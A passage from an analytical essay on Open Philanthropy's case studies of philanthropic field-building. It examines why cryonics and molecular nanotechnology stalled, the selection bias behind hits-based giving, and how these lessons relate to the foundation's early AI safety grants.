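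Some other episodes on Muehlhauser's list have weaker evidence. He wrote that the professional societies had passed over cryobiologists for promotion if they were associated with cryonics. Darwin names one such case, Karow's, and it was Karow himself who thought the association had kept him off the editorial board of the society's journal. The story that cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels comes from an anonymous manager at the supplier. Muehlhauser warned that his source might be biased, but his summary makes these stories seem better supported than they are.

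### Did the cryonicists provoke it?

Darwin's history does not fit Muehlhauser's sequence of steps very well. Darwin says cryonicists answered the attacks mildly until the mid-1980s and became aggressive only after the society changed its bylaws. If so, their disparagement of cryobiologists was a reaction to the exclusion and could not have caused it. Darwin had an obvious reason to remember his own side as polite, but Muehlhauser relied on him for much of the story.

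More evidence supports the idea that publicity caused resentment. David Pegg, a leading researcher on preserving organs, complained in 1989 that the press and public virtually ignored his work in favour of cryonics. At the society's annual meeting in 1981, Darwin gave a slide show about freezing patients. An informant told him that it had alarmed the officers, who worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been there. But Ettinger's book appeared in 1964, and Rowe was still helping in 1968, so publicity alone did not turn cryobiologists against cryonics.

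A more serious problem was probably that cryonicists had begun to freeze people. Several cryobiologists said they would have no quarrel with cryonics if its supporters stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. About a year after the dispute over the abstracts, Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, explained the objections in a letter to its lawyer. He mentioned the media attention, but also the lack of scientific validity and the fees cryonicists charged their clients.

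Darwin compared cryonicists with people who had spinal cord injuries. In the 1970s, these patients raised money for research into a cure that most doctors considered impossible, and the few scientists in the field gladly accepted the money. Darwin noted that the patients asked for research and did not want anyone to change how they were treated in the meantime. Cryonicists, by contrast, were selling a procedure whose success nobody could check for decades, so a cryobiologist who worked with them risked seeming to endorse the sale.

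### Drexler, Smalley and the assemblers

Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. He predicted that assemblers would make goods without pollution, allow people to settle the solar system and bring something close to immortality. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. Muehlhauser's point that publicity came first is only partly right here, because Drexler had published a technical paper on the basic idea in 1981, though his fullest technical case, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992.

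Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together in the right position, while ordinary chemical bonds kept the other atoms in place. He noted that enzymes, the molecules that drive reactions in living cells, do not need fingers either. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make steel or a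 crystal of silicon.

Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together without a liquid and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not meet. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

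Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley's last objection was harder to answer. Drexler had calculations to show that suitable reactions exist, but only experiments could show how many there are and whether a machine could combine enough of them to copy itself. Smalley had not proved that such a machine was impossible either. He wrongly took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work.

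Smalley also believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for all of nanotechnology, which gave him a reason to keep his distance from Drexler whether or not assemblers were possible. Drexler thought the dangers made research more urgent and called for an independent scientific review of his proposals.

### Federal money for a different nanotechnology

The early field growth report says that President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, in 2003 and that the government largely left Drexler out. The initiative actually began in 2000 under President Clinton, after a government working group had spent two years preparing for it, and Bush signed a law in 2003 that gave it a statutory basis. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, lists sources with his open letter, including an October 2000 article titled "Crafting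 A National Nanotechnology Effort".

The correction matters because the best-known quarrels came after the initiative had started. *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003), a blog post about the letters, reported that Drexler and his followers considered Smalley a dinosaur who was out of his depth. Insults in 2003 cannot explain why a programme that began in 2000 favoured chemistry and materials science, although earlier ones might have contributed. The exclusion was also not total, since Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, submitted testimony to the House science committee in April 2003, though this was much less valuable than research funding.

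Drexler's publicity may have helped the scientists who got the money. Smalley, who by 2003 had been a leading advocate of a national research effort for a decade, wrote to Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his journey in nanotechnology. He was apologising to Drexler and may have been generous, but this is still striking evidence because it comes from an opponent. An article in The New Atlantis (2004) went further, claiming that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they were thinking of Drexler's vision and not of products like stain-free trousers. The article was sympathetic to Drexler, and it is hard to know what legislators had in mind.

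McCray (2012), a historian of technology, describes molecular manufacturing and space colonies as examples of "technological enthusiasm", a confidence that technology could solve economic and social problems. He cites an older warning that historians who ignore such enthusiasm miss a central reason people develop new technology. McCray's account makes it plausible that Drexler's book attracted people to the subject, but it does not show how much of the federal budget was due to him.

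Nanotechnology had other sources of support. In 1991, the year Smalley read the book, the National Science Foundation started its first programme devoted to very small structures, with about $6 million. Researchers also had new microscopes that could show and move single atoms, and these were useful without assemblers. Muehlhauser's reading list includes the sociologist Cyrus Mody's study of the community that grew up around these instruments. The government might therefore have funded much of the same research even if Drexler had never written for the public.

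Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, describe a highly political process of deciding whose work counts as nanotechnology, which affects funding and legislation. The word was valuable, and the chemists could use it without accepting Drexler's machines. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, observed that enthusiasts for nanotechnology often presented it as both revolutionary and nothing very new. Calling it revolutionary attracts money, while saying it is nothing very new reassures people who worry about the risks, but Drexler's warnings made that claim harder to believe.

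On balance, the publicity probably helped nanotechnology in the broad sense, including research on new materials, but did little for assemblers. A donor who wanted to advance Drexler's research programme would have been disappointed.

### Whether the scientists were right to stay away

The simplest explanation for the slow growth is that both fields made doubtful claims and scientists sensibly worked on something else. Critics of cryonics sometimes got details wrong. On Australian television in 1990, Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, told Darwin that ice forms inside the cells of frozen patients and destroys them. Darwin cited a review in which Mazur, also an opponent of cryonics, explains that cells lose water and do not freeze inside if they cool slowly enough. By Darwin's figures, embryos would have to cool about 50 times faster than cryonics patients do before ice formed inside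 their cells. Darwin seems to have been right about the ice, but ruling out one kind of damage does not show that anyone could repair the rest.

The prospects of the two fields are also connected, because Alcor, a cryonics organisation, expects to need molecular nanotechnology to revive its patients. *Will Cryonics Work?*, written by an advocate, puts the chance of success at 85% or more, but only if the patient is well preserved, the future is not dystopian, and molecular nanotechnology and the other technology needed for revival develop roughly as expected. If these three conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 11%. Anyone who agrees with Smalley about assemblers should also be more doubtful about cryonics. Because of this connection, a funder can learn less from these two cases than from two unrelated failures, and the collection has few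 failures.

Muehlhauser's other cases suggest that rudeness and publicity do not usually stop a field from growing. Douglas Baird recalled that Richard Posner, a leading scholar of law and economics, would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining that everyone in it was completely wrong, yet law and economics flourished. Hayek reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* decades before his ideas prevailed. But legal scholars could read Posner's arguments and judge them at once, and they often found that he had a point, whereas cryonicists had no revived patient to show and Drexler had no assembler.

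The doubtful claims are therefore the more likely main cause in both cases, but they do not explain everything. Cryobiologists could reasonably refuse to endorse cryonics, but that did not justify rejecting sound research on dogs because of who had done it. Darwin also reports that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to dismiss a well-known organ researcher for privately belonging to a cryonics organisation. Such treatment probably kept some young scientists away. The society's 2017 policy change offers a partial test. If the rule had been a major obstacle, more cryobiologists should have worked openly on cronics afterwards. A slow increase would not settle the question, because cryonics could keep its bad reputation after the rule changed.

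### Publicity before technical results

Muehlhauser's account amounts to a warning that researchers in a young field should do serious technical work before they seek publicity, and should not insult people in neighbouring fields. Open Philanthropy had reason to take this seriously when it considered publicity about AI risk. Politeness takes little effort, so it is good advice even if rudeness did little harm in these cases. Avoiding publicity, however, could mean losing recruits. A popular book attracted Smalley, a very able scientist, although he later became an opponent.

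The history of cryonics also suggests that a funder might reduce scientists' opposition to a new field by paying for mainstream research. Ettinger and Saul Kent, another early cryonicist, believed that cryobiologists would have supported cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if cryonicists had been able to fund a good deal of such research. John Baust's case is some evidence against this. He accepted money for cryonics-related research in the late 1960s, but in 1985 he chaired the session at which Meryman attacked cryonics, and he reportedly compared publishing cryonicists' work to publishing the experiments of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele.

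Grants could still have paid for evidence, whether or not they improved goodwill. In 1974 Jerome Sherman, an established cryobiologist, offered to test how well existing freezing methods worked and look for ways to improve them. The cryonicists turned him down because they could not afford the research.

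## Whether the cases were a fair sample

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are the only fields in Open Philanthropy's collection that hardly grew. Almost every other case ended with a new law, a lasting institution or a thriving field. Philanthropy as a whole almost certainly succeeds less often, so what a funder can learn from the collection depends on how Open Philanthropy chose the cases.

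### How Open Philanthropy chose them

Open Philanthropy used one rule to choose cases for the studies it commissioned and another for the early field growth report. It gave the historians cases that looked like successes. According to Coefficient Giving, the organisation also especially wanted role models whose impact had taken time to appear, because it believed that philanthropy often works best over long periods.

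Studying only programmes that someone had praised works well for testing reputations, as the studies of homelessness and HIV drug prices show. But it's no guide to how often such programmes succeed, because it leaves out those that nobody praised.

The preference for slow successes also weakens Coefficient Giving's lesson that funders should persist for many years, because a funder that looks for slow successes will naturally find that success takes a long time. The preference was not strict, though, since a few of the cases were quick.

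Muehlhauser chose the cases for the early field growth report differently. He collected candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier work, a large almanac of American philanthropy, his colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then chose among them mostly by how closely each case resembled research on AI risk, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and by whether there were good sources on its history.

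Choosing cases by resemblance is better than choosing them by apparent success because it doesn't depend on how each case turned out, and it led to the inclusion of two fields that hardly grew. It also focused the work on the decision Open Philanthropy had to make. But Muehlhauser judged the resemblance himself, and in some cases it is loose. Geriatrics was already a medical specialty when the Hartford Foundation took it up, and environmentalism was a mass movement.

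The need for good sources brings back some of the bias towards success, because historians mostly write about fields that became important. If a dozen researchers work on a subject until their grant runs out and then move on, they may leave a few conference papers and no history. Cryonics is unusual because its supporters wrote a great deal about their own setbacks.

Muehlhauser's conclusion that the obvious methods often work also rests partly on cases he studied briefly and did not describe. He published his list of candidates, so readers can see which fields he considered, but they can't check what he concluded about each one.

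### Two movements that grew on small donations

A collection of cases about foundations provides little evidence of what happens without them. Environmentalism and animal advocacy come closest to providing it, because both movements relied mainly on members and small donors.

American environmentalism grew fast. In a 1965 Gallup poll, 17% of people chose cleaner air and water as a problem that deserved more government attention, and by 1970, 53% did. Between 1960 and 1985, the Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members to 246,000, and the National Audubon Society from 32,000 to 400,000. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969 and 88 by the mid-1980s.

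Foundations helped start the new groups, and philanthropists supported Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*. But Muehlhauser thought that large funders had assisted very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in April 1970. Histories often say that 20 million people took part. He could not find the original source for this number, but he noted that the day would still have been enormous with a third as many people. He considered the movement's success relatively "organic" and even accidental.

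Organised animal advocacy is much older. A society founded in Liverpool in 1809 soon failed, but one founded in London in 1824 became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and inspired similar groups in other countries. The movement declined in the first half of the twentieth century and revived after Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) described factory farming to the British public. The philosopher Peter Singer read Harrison's book and later wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975). When Open Philanthropy's Lewis Bollard asked about 40 leaders of the movement what had drawn them in, more than half mentioned Singer's book.

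Some of the farm animal welfare movement's later victories required little of campaigners. In 2008 California voters banned certain very small crates for pigs and calves. The Humane Society of the United States then announced plans for a similar vote in Michigan, and farmers there lobbied for a state ban with a longer deadline to avoid the campaign. Large donors had arrived only recently when Muehlhauser wrote in 2017. His main source was Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants. Bollard knew the movement well but also had a professional interest in it.

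The two movements show that a cause can grow very large without depending on a few rich funders. This makes it harder to credit a foundation with a field's growth just because it was funding the field at the time. But neither movement closely resembles a small research field, which needs specialists and doesn't have 246,000 members whose dues could pay them.

Animal advocacy also shows that how successful a field looks depends on when it is judged. A historian writing in 1940 might reasonably have concluded that the movement was over.

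### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Unclear" means that the available histories do not establish whether the funders were active or passive.

| Case | Main funders | Active or passive | Outside causes | Who benefited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care for homeless people | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, Pew | Active | Activists, a new Senate majority | Homeless people | Federal programme in 1987 |
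| Drug safety | Pew | Active | Support from companies and officials | Patients | Federal law in 2012 |
| Affordable Care Act | Atlantic and older health funders | Mixed | Democratic majorities, deals with industry | People without insurance | Federal law in 2010 |
| Marriage equality | Haas Jr. Fund, Gill Foundation | Passive, then active | Changing attitudes | Same-sex couples | Supreme Court ruling in 2015 |
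| HIV drug prices | Clinton Foundation, among others | Active | Activists, Indian manufacturers | People with HIV in poor countries | Price fell to $140 a year |
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | Field Foundation, later Ford and others | Active, then mostly passive | Reagan's budget cuts, welfare reform | People on low incomes | Lasting think tank, some state tax credits |
| Center for Global Development | Ed Scott | Active | Growing interest in development | People in poor countries, by intention | Lasting think tank |
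| Pugwash conferences | Cyrus Eaton, later Ford | Mostly passive | Fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis | The public in many countries | Some contribution to arms control |
| Nunn–Lugar Act | Carnegie, MacArthur | Active | Soviet collapse | The public in many countries | Law in 1991, thousands of warheads dismantled |
| Conservative legal movement | Olin, Scaife and others | Passive, then active | Weak competition in legal scholarship | Conservatives, some businesses | Strong position in law schools and courts |
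| Neoliberalism | Businesses and wealthy donors | Unclear | Economic crises of the 1970s | Businesses and the wealthy, among others | Influence on many governments |
| Bioethics | Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, federal agencies | Unclear | Scandals, new technology, neglect by doctors | Patients, though this is disputed | Authority over medical ethics |
| Geriatrics | Hartford Foundation | Active | An ageing population | Older patients | Larger field, but too few doctors |
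| Cryonics | Individual philanthropists | Unclear | Opposition from cryobiologists | Clients, if revival ever works | Hardly grew |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Individual philanthropists | Unclear | Federal money for other research | Nobody yet | Hardly grew |
| Environmentalism | Small donors, with early foundation grants | Mostly neither | Sudden rise in public concern | The public, wildlife | Major laws, mass membership |
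| Animal advocacy | Small donors, recently some large ones | Mostly neither | Wider humanitarian reform | Animals | Laws and company pledges |

A funder can't tell from the table whether active funding works better than passive funding. Most of the successful cases involved active funding, but the table contains no failure in which the funder was clearly active or clearly passive, so the two success rates can't be compared. Even if active funders failed nine times out of ten and passive funders only half the time, most successes could still involve active funding if enough funders were active.

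Outside events helped in every successful case, but this is limited evidence that timing matters a great deal, because failures can have the same advantages. The climate bill had them, and it failed in the same Congress that passed the health law.

In most of the cases, the people who benefited had little money or power. This is some evidence against the idea that movements succeed only when they benefit the rich. The evidence is weaker because Open Philanthropy already prefers causes of that kind, which may have affected which cases it studied.

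### The argument for hits-based giving

In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky used history to defend grants that were more than 90% likely to fail. He argued that, in at least a few cases, philanthropists had funded something with no clear reason to expect success and got results large enough to make up for many failures. His three examples were the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the conservative legal movement. He chose them for the size of their effects and did not claim that all the effects were good.

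The Green Revolution was a large rise in harvests in poorer countries in the second half of the twentieth century. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed more productive crops, first in Mexico. Scientists later adapted the crops to other climates. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published in 2018, Karnofsky said he believed India had gone from importing wheat to exporting it. He thought governments would probably not have paid for such work then, because reducing poverty abroad was a lower priority.

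The pill began with a much smaller sum, $40,000 from Katharine McCormick, a rich supporter of women's rights with a degree in science. Margaret Sanger, a campaigner for birth control, knew that the scientist Gregory Pincus had been studying fertility in rabbits, and took the idea of a contraceptive pill to McCormick in the early 1950s. Jonathan Eig's history *The Birth of the Pill* credits McCormick as the only funder of the crucial early research. Governments had little interest in such controversial work. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

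The argument depends most on these two stories, but Open Philanthropy never commissioned a historian to check either of them. The essay relied on Wikipedia for the claim that the Green Revolution saved more than a billion people from starvation. The studies Open Philanthropy did commission often found that a funder had played a smaller part than its reputation suggested, and the same could be true here. Budiman gives part of the credit for the Green Revolution to governments, private companies and the Ford Foundation.

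Even so, the Rockefeller Foundation might have done extraordinarily well while deserving only a small share of the credit. Suppose the figure of a billion lives is right and the foundation was responsible for 1% of it, or ten million lives. Karnofsky told Wiblin that GiveWell's charities could prevent an infant's death for every few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, saving ten million lives would cost $30 billion. A success of that size could make up for a huge amount of money wasted on other projects.

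This is a good defence of what the Rockefeller Foundation did, but a new funder does not know whether it is about to fund the next Green Revolution or one of the many ideas that fail.

### The footnote on survivorship bias

Karnofsky acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote to the essay. He accepted that survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy by its successes while overlooking its failures, was possible, but replied that his examples did not come from a huge number of possibilities. He thought that, before they made their gifts, all these philanthropists would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent funders interested in their issues.

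If he is right, there can't have been thousands of similar funders whose failures everybody has forgotten. McCormick was one of very few rich people who might have paid for research on birth control in the early 1950s, and she paid for the research that worked. Because there were so few possible funders, her success is more impressive than that of one lottery winner among millions of players.

But the reply is about the number of funders, and a new funder needs to know how often grants succeed. The Rockefeller Foundation made a great many grants, and a few of them produced the Green Revolution. Karnofsky also chose the issues after he knew how they had turned out. Birth control may have had only a handful of likely funders, but so did many other issues. If a donor had instead achieved something equally dramatic on one of those, that donor would be in the essay.

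A historian could test the reply by listing the largest American foundations in 1950 and following all their main programmes over the next few decades. This would take much more work than studying three success stories, but it would give a rough idea of how often such foundations succeed.

### Why the rate of success matters

Open Philanthropy's essay illustrates its reasoning with two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The two are equally good on average, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

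Suppose, again only for illustration, that the real chance of success is one in 30. The risky grant would then save about 167 lives on average, a third as many as the certain grant. A funder who makes 30 risky grants could expect one success, which would save 5,000 lives for $30 million, or $6,000 per life. At the original 10%, the funder could expect three successes from the same 30 grants, at $2,000 per life.

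In both cases, each success costs $1 million, saves 5,000 lives and makes an excellent story. Success stories show how large a win was, but not how often wins happen, and the funder needs to know both to decide whether the risky grant is the better choice.

The funder would need a long time to learn from its own results whether its chance of success is 10% or one in 30. Ten grants in a row will all fail about 35% of the time at the higher rate and about 71% of the time at the lower one. Ten failures should therefore make the funder more pessimistic, but they are far from proof of the lower rate. Thirty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is 4% at the higher rate and 36% at the lower one, but by then the funder would have spent $30 million. A fair sample of historical cases could have provided some of this information for much less money.

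The same problem affects the principles that Karnofsky drew from the successes. He suggested that any rule that would have systematically discouraged the biggest successes is probably wrong for hits-based giving. He therefore chose not to require strong evidence, defer to experts or avoid controversy. But nobody can tell whether a rule is worth keeping without also looking at the bad projects it would have rejected. A rule that would have rejected the Green Revolution has a serious drawback, but it might also have rejected a hundred bad projects.

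Karnofsky acknowledged in the essay that he didn't know enough about the philanthropists behind past successes to say much with confidence. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described the case studies as "cherry-picked", though he said they had still pushed him towards hits-based giving. He said Open Philanthropy concentrated on successes because there are many more failures and many more ways to fail.

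That is a sensible reason not to write a 10,000-word history of every failure. But a funder can count failures without explaining them. Even a rough list of what a foundation tried in a given decade, with a sentence on each result, would help in estimating the foundation's success rate.

### The cases that are missing

The most important gap in the sample is failed foundation programmes, which GiveWell's proposed list of expensive failures would have covered. The success stories do include a few failures, such as the first conservative law firms and the Overseas Development Council, but these appear because they help to explain someone else's success. They are still useful because they had substantial funding and capable people and did badly anyway.

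No case covers a field that grew with philanthropic help and then clearly did harm. Some people would say that neoliberalism or the conservative legal movement did, but others admire both. Eugenics, which American foundations helped fund in the early twentieth century, would be a less disputed example. Open Philanthropy's essay advises funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and a case study of a harmful field would help them picture it.

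A chance of harm also lowers the risky grant's average value. If the grant has a one-in-30 chance of saving 5,000 lives and a one-in-60 chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its average value falls from about 167 lives saved to about 83.

The cases also include no technical safety field, meaning one in which researchers try to make a powerful technology less dangerous. Aircraft safety, nuclear reactor safety and computer security would be natural comparisons for AI safety. Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled AI risk research at an early stage, though their subjects are mostly very different. Companies and governments have strong reasons to pay for safer aircraft, so a study of technical safety fields might find that foundations mattered little, which would also be useful to know.

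### Samples chosen in other ways

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI. They wanted to know when a field becomes self-sustaining, so that it can attract money and researchers without depending on one small group. They recorded whether each of 29 conditions, such as an early prototype or a network of researchers, was present in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020.

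Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took five years, and meat grown from animal cells took 63. The number of conditions present was a fairly good guide to whether a field would become self-sustaining in the next year. This was unlikely with fewer than 13 conditions and much more likely with more than 20.

Their result on funding shows why it is useful to include failures. They checked whether each field had received at least $1 million a year, in 1990 prices, from funders who accepted a real chance of failure. All eight successful fields had this money before they became self-sustaining. They might have concluded from those eight alone that such funding works. But the two unsuccessful fields had also had it for ten years or more, so it was not enough by itself.

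One of the unsuccessful fields, atomically precise manufacturing, is essentially the molecular nanotechnology that Muehlhauser studied. The other is research on reversing ageing. Both lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas none of the eight successful fields had either problem when it became self-sustaining. This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that conflict with established scientists can hold a field back. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that both goals were too far out of reach, and two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

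Snodin acknowledged these limits. He and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field. The same person judged both the field's conditions and its year of success, which could make the two seem more closely connected than they were. They favoured relatively large fields, partly because information on them was easier to find. Snodin also thought they had probably chosen the two unsuccessful fields because they knew of them through effective altruists and futurists. Cryonics has many supporters in the same circles. The two collections together contain only three fields that clearly failed to take off, all of them unusually ambitious.

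The study also gives a different impression of who pays for new fields. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment mostly emphasise technical advances, determined scientists and government money. Quantum computing took off after Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could break common codes, and the US government announced funding. Several governments rushed into fusion after a false report of success made them think a race had started. A rich individual is prominent only in cultured meat, where Google's co-founder Sergey Brin paid for the public unveiling of a prototype burger in 2013.

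Philanthropy may have mattered more than these short accounts suggest. They date the start of AI as a self-sustaining field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for. Somebody studying technology may miss a grant that somebody studying philanthropy would notice, so each kind of sample has its own bias. Still, most of these fields seem to have grown without a large foundation behind them, and that is hard to see from Open Philanthropy's cases.

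The RNA vaccine case also partly fills the gap on technical safety. Early RNA treatments caused deadly side effects in animals, and most funders lost interest in the mid-1990s. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade and solved it in 2005, and commercial interest followed. The technology could not succeed without this safety work, so companies had a reason to care about it once it was done.

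Animal Ethics' *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020) uses published histories and interviews to compare three fields. Animal welfare science and conservation biology both grew large. Cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds through their behaviour, stayed small, though it made other scientists more willing to attribute minds to animals. The two larger fields had strong support from outside academia. Concern about factory farming led governments to fund research on animal welfare, and conservation groups paid for much of the effort to create conservation biology. Cognitive ethology had only the usual academic grants.

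Animal Ethics suggests that early cognitive ethologists may have lost possible supporters by avoiding ethical claims. They avoided these claims to look neutral to other scientists, but this meant animal charities did not see the work as relevant to their own. Cryonics had nearly the opposite problem, as its close ties to a cause put scientists off. A new field may have to choose between scientists' respect and outside funding.

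Three fields are too few to show that outside support made the difference, since governments and charities may prefer subjects the public already cares about. The sample also overlaps with Muehlhauser's. Harrison's *Animal Machines* helped start both animal welfare science and the modern campaign against factory farming, and conservation biology gained from the same public concern as environmentalism. Animal Ethics had difficulty drawing clear generalisations and thought many of the useful steps were relatively common sense. This agrees with Muehlhauser's conclusion, though neither study can show how often such steps work.

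### What success stories can still teach

The best defence of the collection is that a single success can show that something is possible and how it happened. A funder who doubts that paying for academic research could change a law within weeks can follow the steps in the Nunn–Lugar Act case, from the Harvard study to the briefing to the draft bill. The funder can learn from these steps without knowing how many similar studies nobody read. Clear successes suit this purpose because a project that achieved nothing has no such steps to follow.

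Success stories can also help a funder who is too timid, because a few good examples are enough to disprove the assumption that foundations only ever make small improvements. Karnofsky said the size of some of the successes had surprised him. The rest of the case for hits-based giving doesn't depend on history. In its essay, Open Philanthropy also argues that philanthropists are freer than governments or companies to back unproven ideas, and that venture capitalists already make money from a few large successes among many failures.

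This defence supports more ambition but doesn't establish how much more. A funder choosing between GiveWell's charities and a risky new field still needs some estimate of the odds of success. Knowing the steps a successful project took helps less than it seems to, because failed projects may have taken the same ones. Other foundations have surely paid for excellent studies and arranged meetings with senators that led to nothing. Without examining those cases, it is hard to know which steps in the Nunn–Lugar story mattered.

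Open Philanthropy's public accounts have continued to favour successes. Budiman's July 2024 list of seven "wins" explains the names of rooms in Open Philanthropy's San Francisco office. The wins are the Green Revolution, the pill, the Nunn–Lugar Act, marriage equality, deworming, cage-free eggs and *Sesame Street*, which grew out of a study that the Carnegie Corporation funded in 1967. Few organisations would name a room after a failed grant, so the absence of failures from this list is unsurprising.

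But two of the seven are odd choices for a list of proven successes. The Rockefeller Foundation nearly eliminated hookworm in the American South between 1910 and 1920, and one later study linked its campaign to better school attendance and earnings. But Budiman concedes that the long-term impact of today's deworming programmes is uncertain and could be close to zero. She defends them because they are cheap and could have a large benefit, which is a good reason to fund them but not to count them as successes.

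The cage-free campaigns have firmer results. Food companies had kept 89% of the pledges that were due by 2023. Open Philanthropy was the campaigns' main funder, so it was judging its own work. But it also has records of its other farm animal grants, including the disappointing ones, so it could work out how often those grants succeed, which nobody can do for the Rockefeller Foundation of the 1940s from the success stories alone.

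## How the cases entered Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking

Open Philanthropy was already funding research on AI risk in August 2015, 20 months before it published the early field growth report, so the report can't explain why Open Philanthropy took up the subject. But Karnofsky had been reading about philanthropy's successes since 2012, and he later said they had changed how he judged speculative projects in general.

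| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Grant towards the Future of Life Institute's request for proposals | $1,186,000 |
| April 2016 | Muehlhauser interviews Norman Volk about the Hartford Foundation | |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority | |
| August 2016 | Grant to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
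| September 2016 | Karnofsky explains how his views have changed | |
| March 2017 | Grant to OpenAI | $30 million |
| April 2017 | Early field growth report | |
| Mid-2017 | Daniel Dewey's talk on the AI programme | |
| 2018 | First AI fellowships for doctoral students | |
| Early 2019 | Grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million |
| January 2021 | Renewal for the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 over five years |

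### From the first grant to the fellowships

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, invited researchers to propose projects that would keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk had given $10 million for the programme, and the institute planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute as the proposals came in and found that the good ones would cost more than the money available. The resulting grant, which Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015, added about a fifth to the first round. The reason for making it, that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, does not depend on lessons from history.

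Karnofsky set out a much larger plan in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He used the term for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covers the dangers, including deliberate misuse and accidents in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He announced that the subject would get more senior staff time that year than any other.

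The second post also lists what Open Philanthropy expected to fund: academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops, individual researchers, fellowships and independent policy analysis. These are most of the methods that Muehlhauser, 11 months later, would describe as obvious. Karnofsky mentioned that staff were looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow, so he made the plan before that research was finished.

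Even before its publication, the research could have affected the plan. Muehlhauser interviewed Volk on 1 April 2016, about a month before Karnofsky's post, and may have told colleagues what he was learning. But Karnofsky hardly needed the Hartford Foundation's example to think of centres, fellowships and requests for proposals. Universities and governments have supported science through centres and fellowships for generations, and Open Philanthropy had just helped to fund a request for proposals.

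The grants soon followed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its five-year grant, worth about $1.1 million a year, on 29 August 2016. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, led the centre. Open Philanthropy expected it to help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. This field-building grant came eight months before the early field growth report.

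The largest early grant was $30 million, which Open Philanthropy made in March 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, though Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates it to 2016. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, still called the partnership "pretty early" in a 2017 talk.

That talk, Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), is the best account of how the programme stood soon after the early field growth report. Dewey discussed a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind that came out in June 2017, so he was speaking at least two months after the report. He hoped to offer a fellowship for doctoral students that autumn, and the first seven fellows started in 2018. In early 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre on AI policy at Georgetown University.

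### Why Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism community. He found them interesting but doubted them, mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that experts had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to give them. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser then led.

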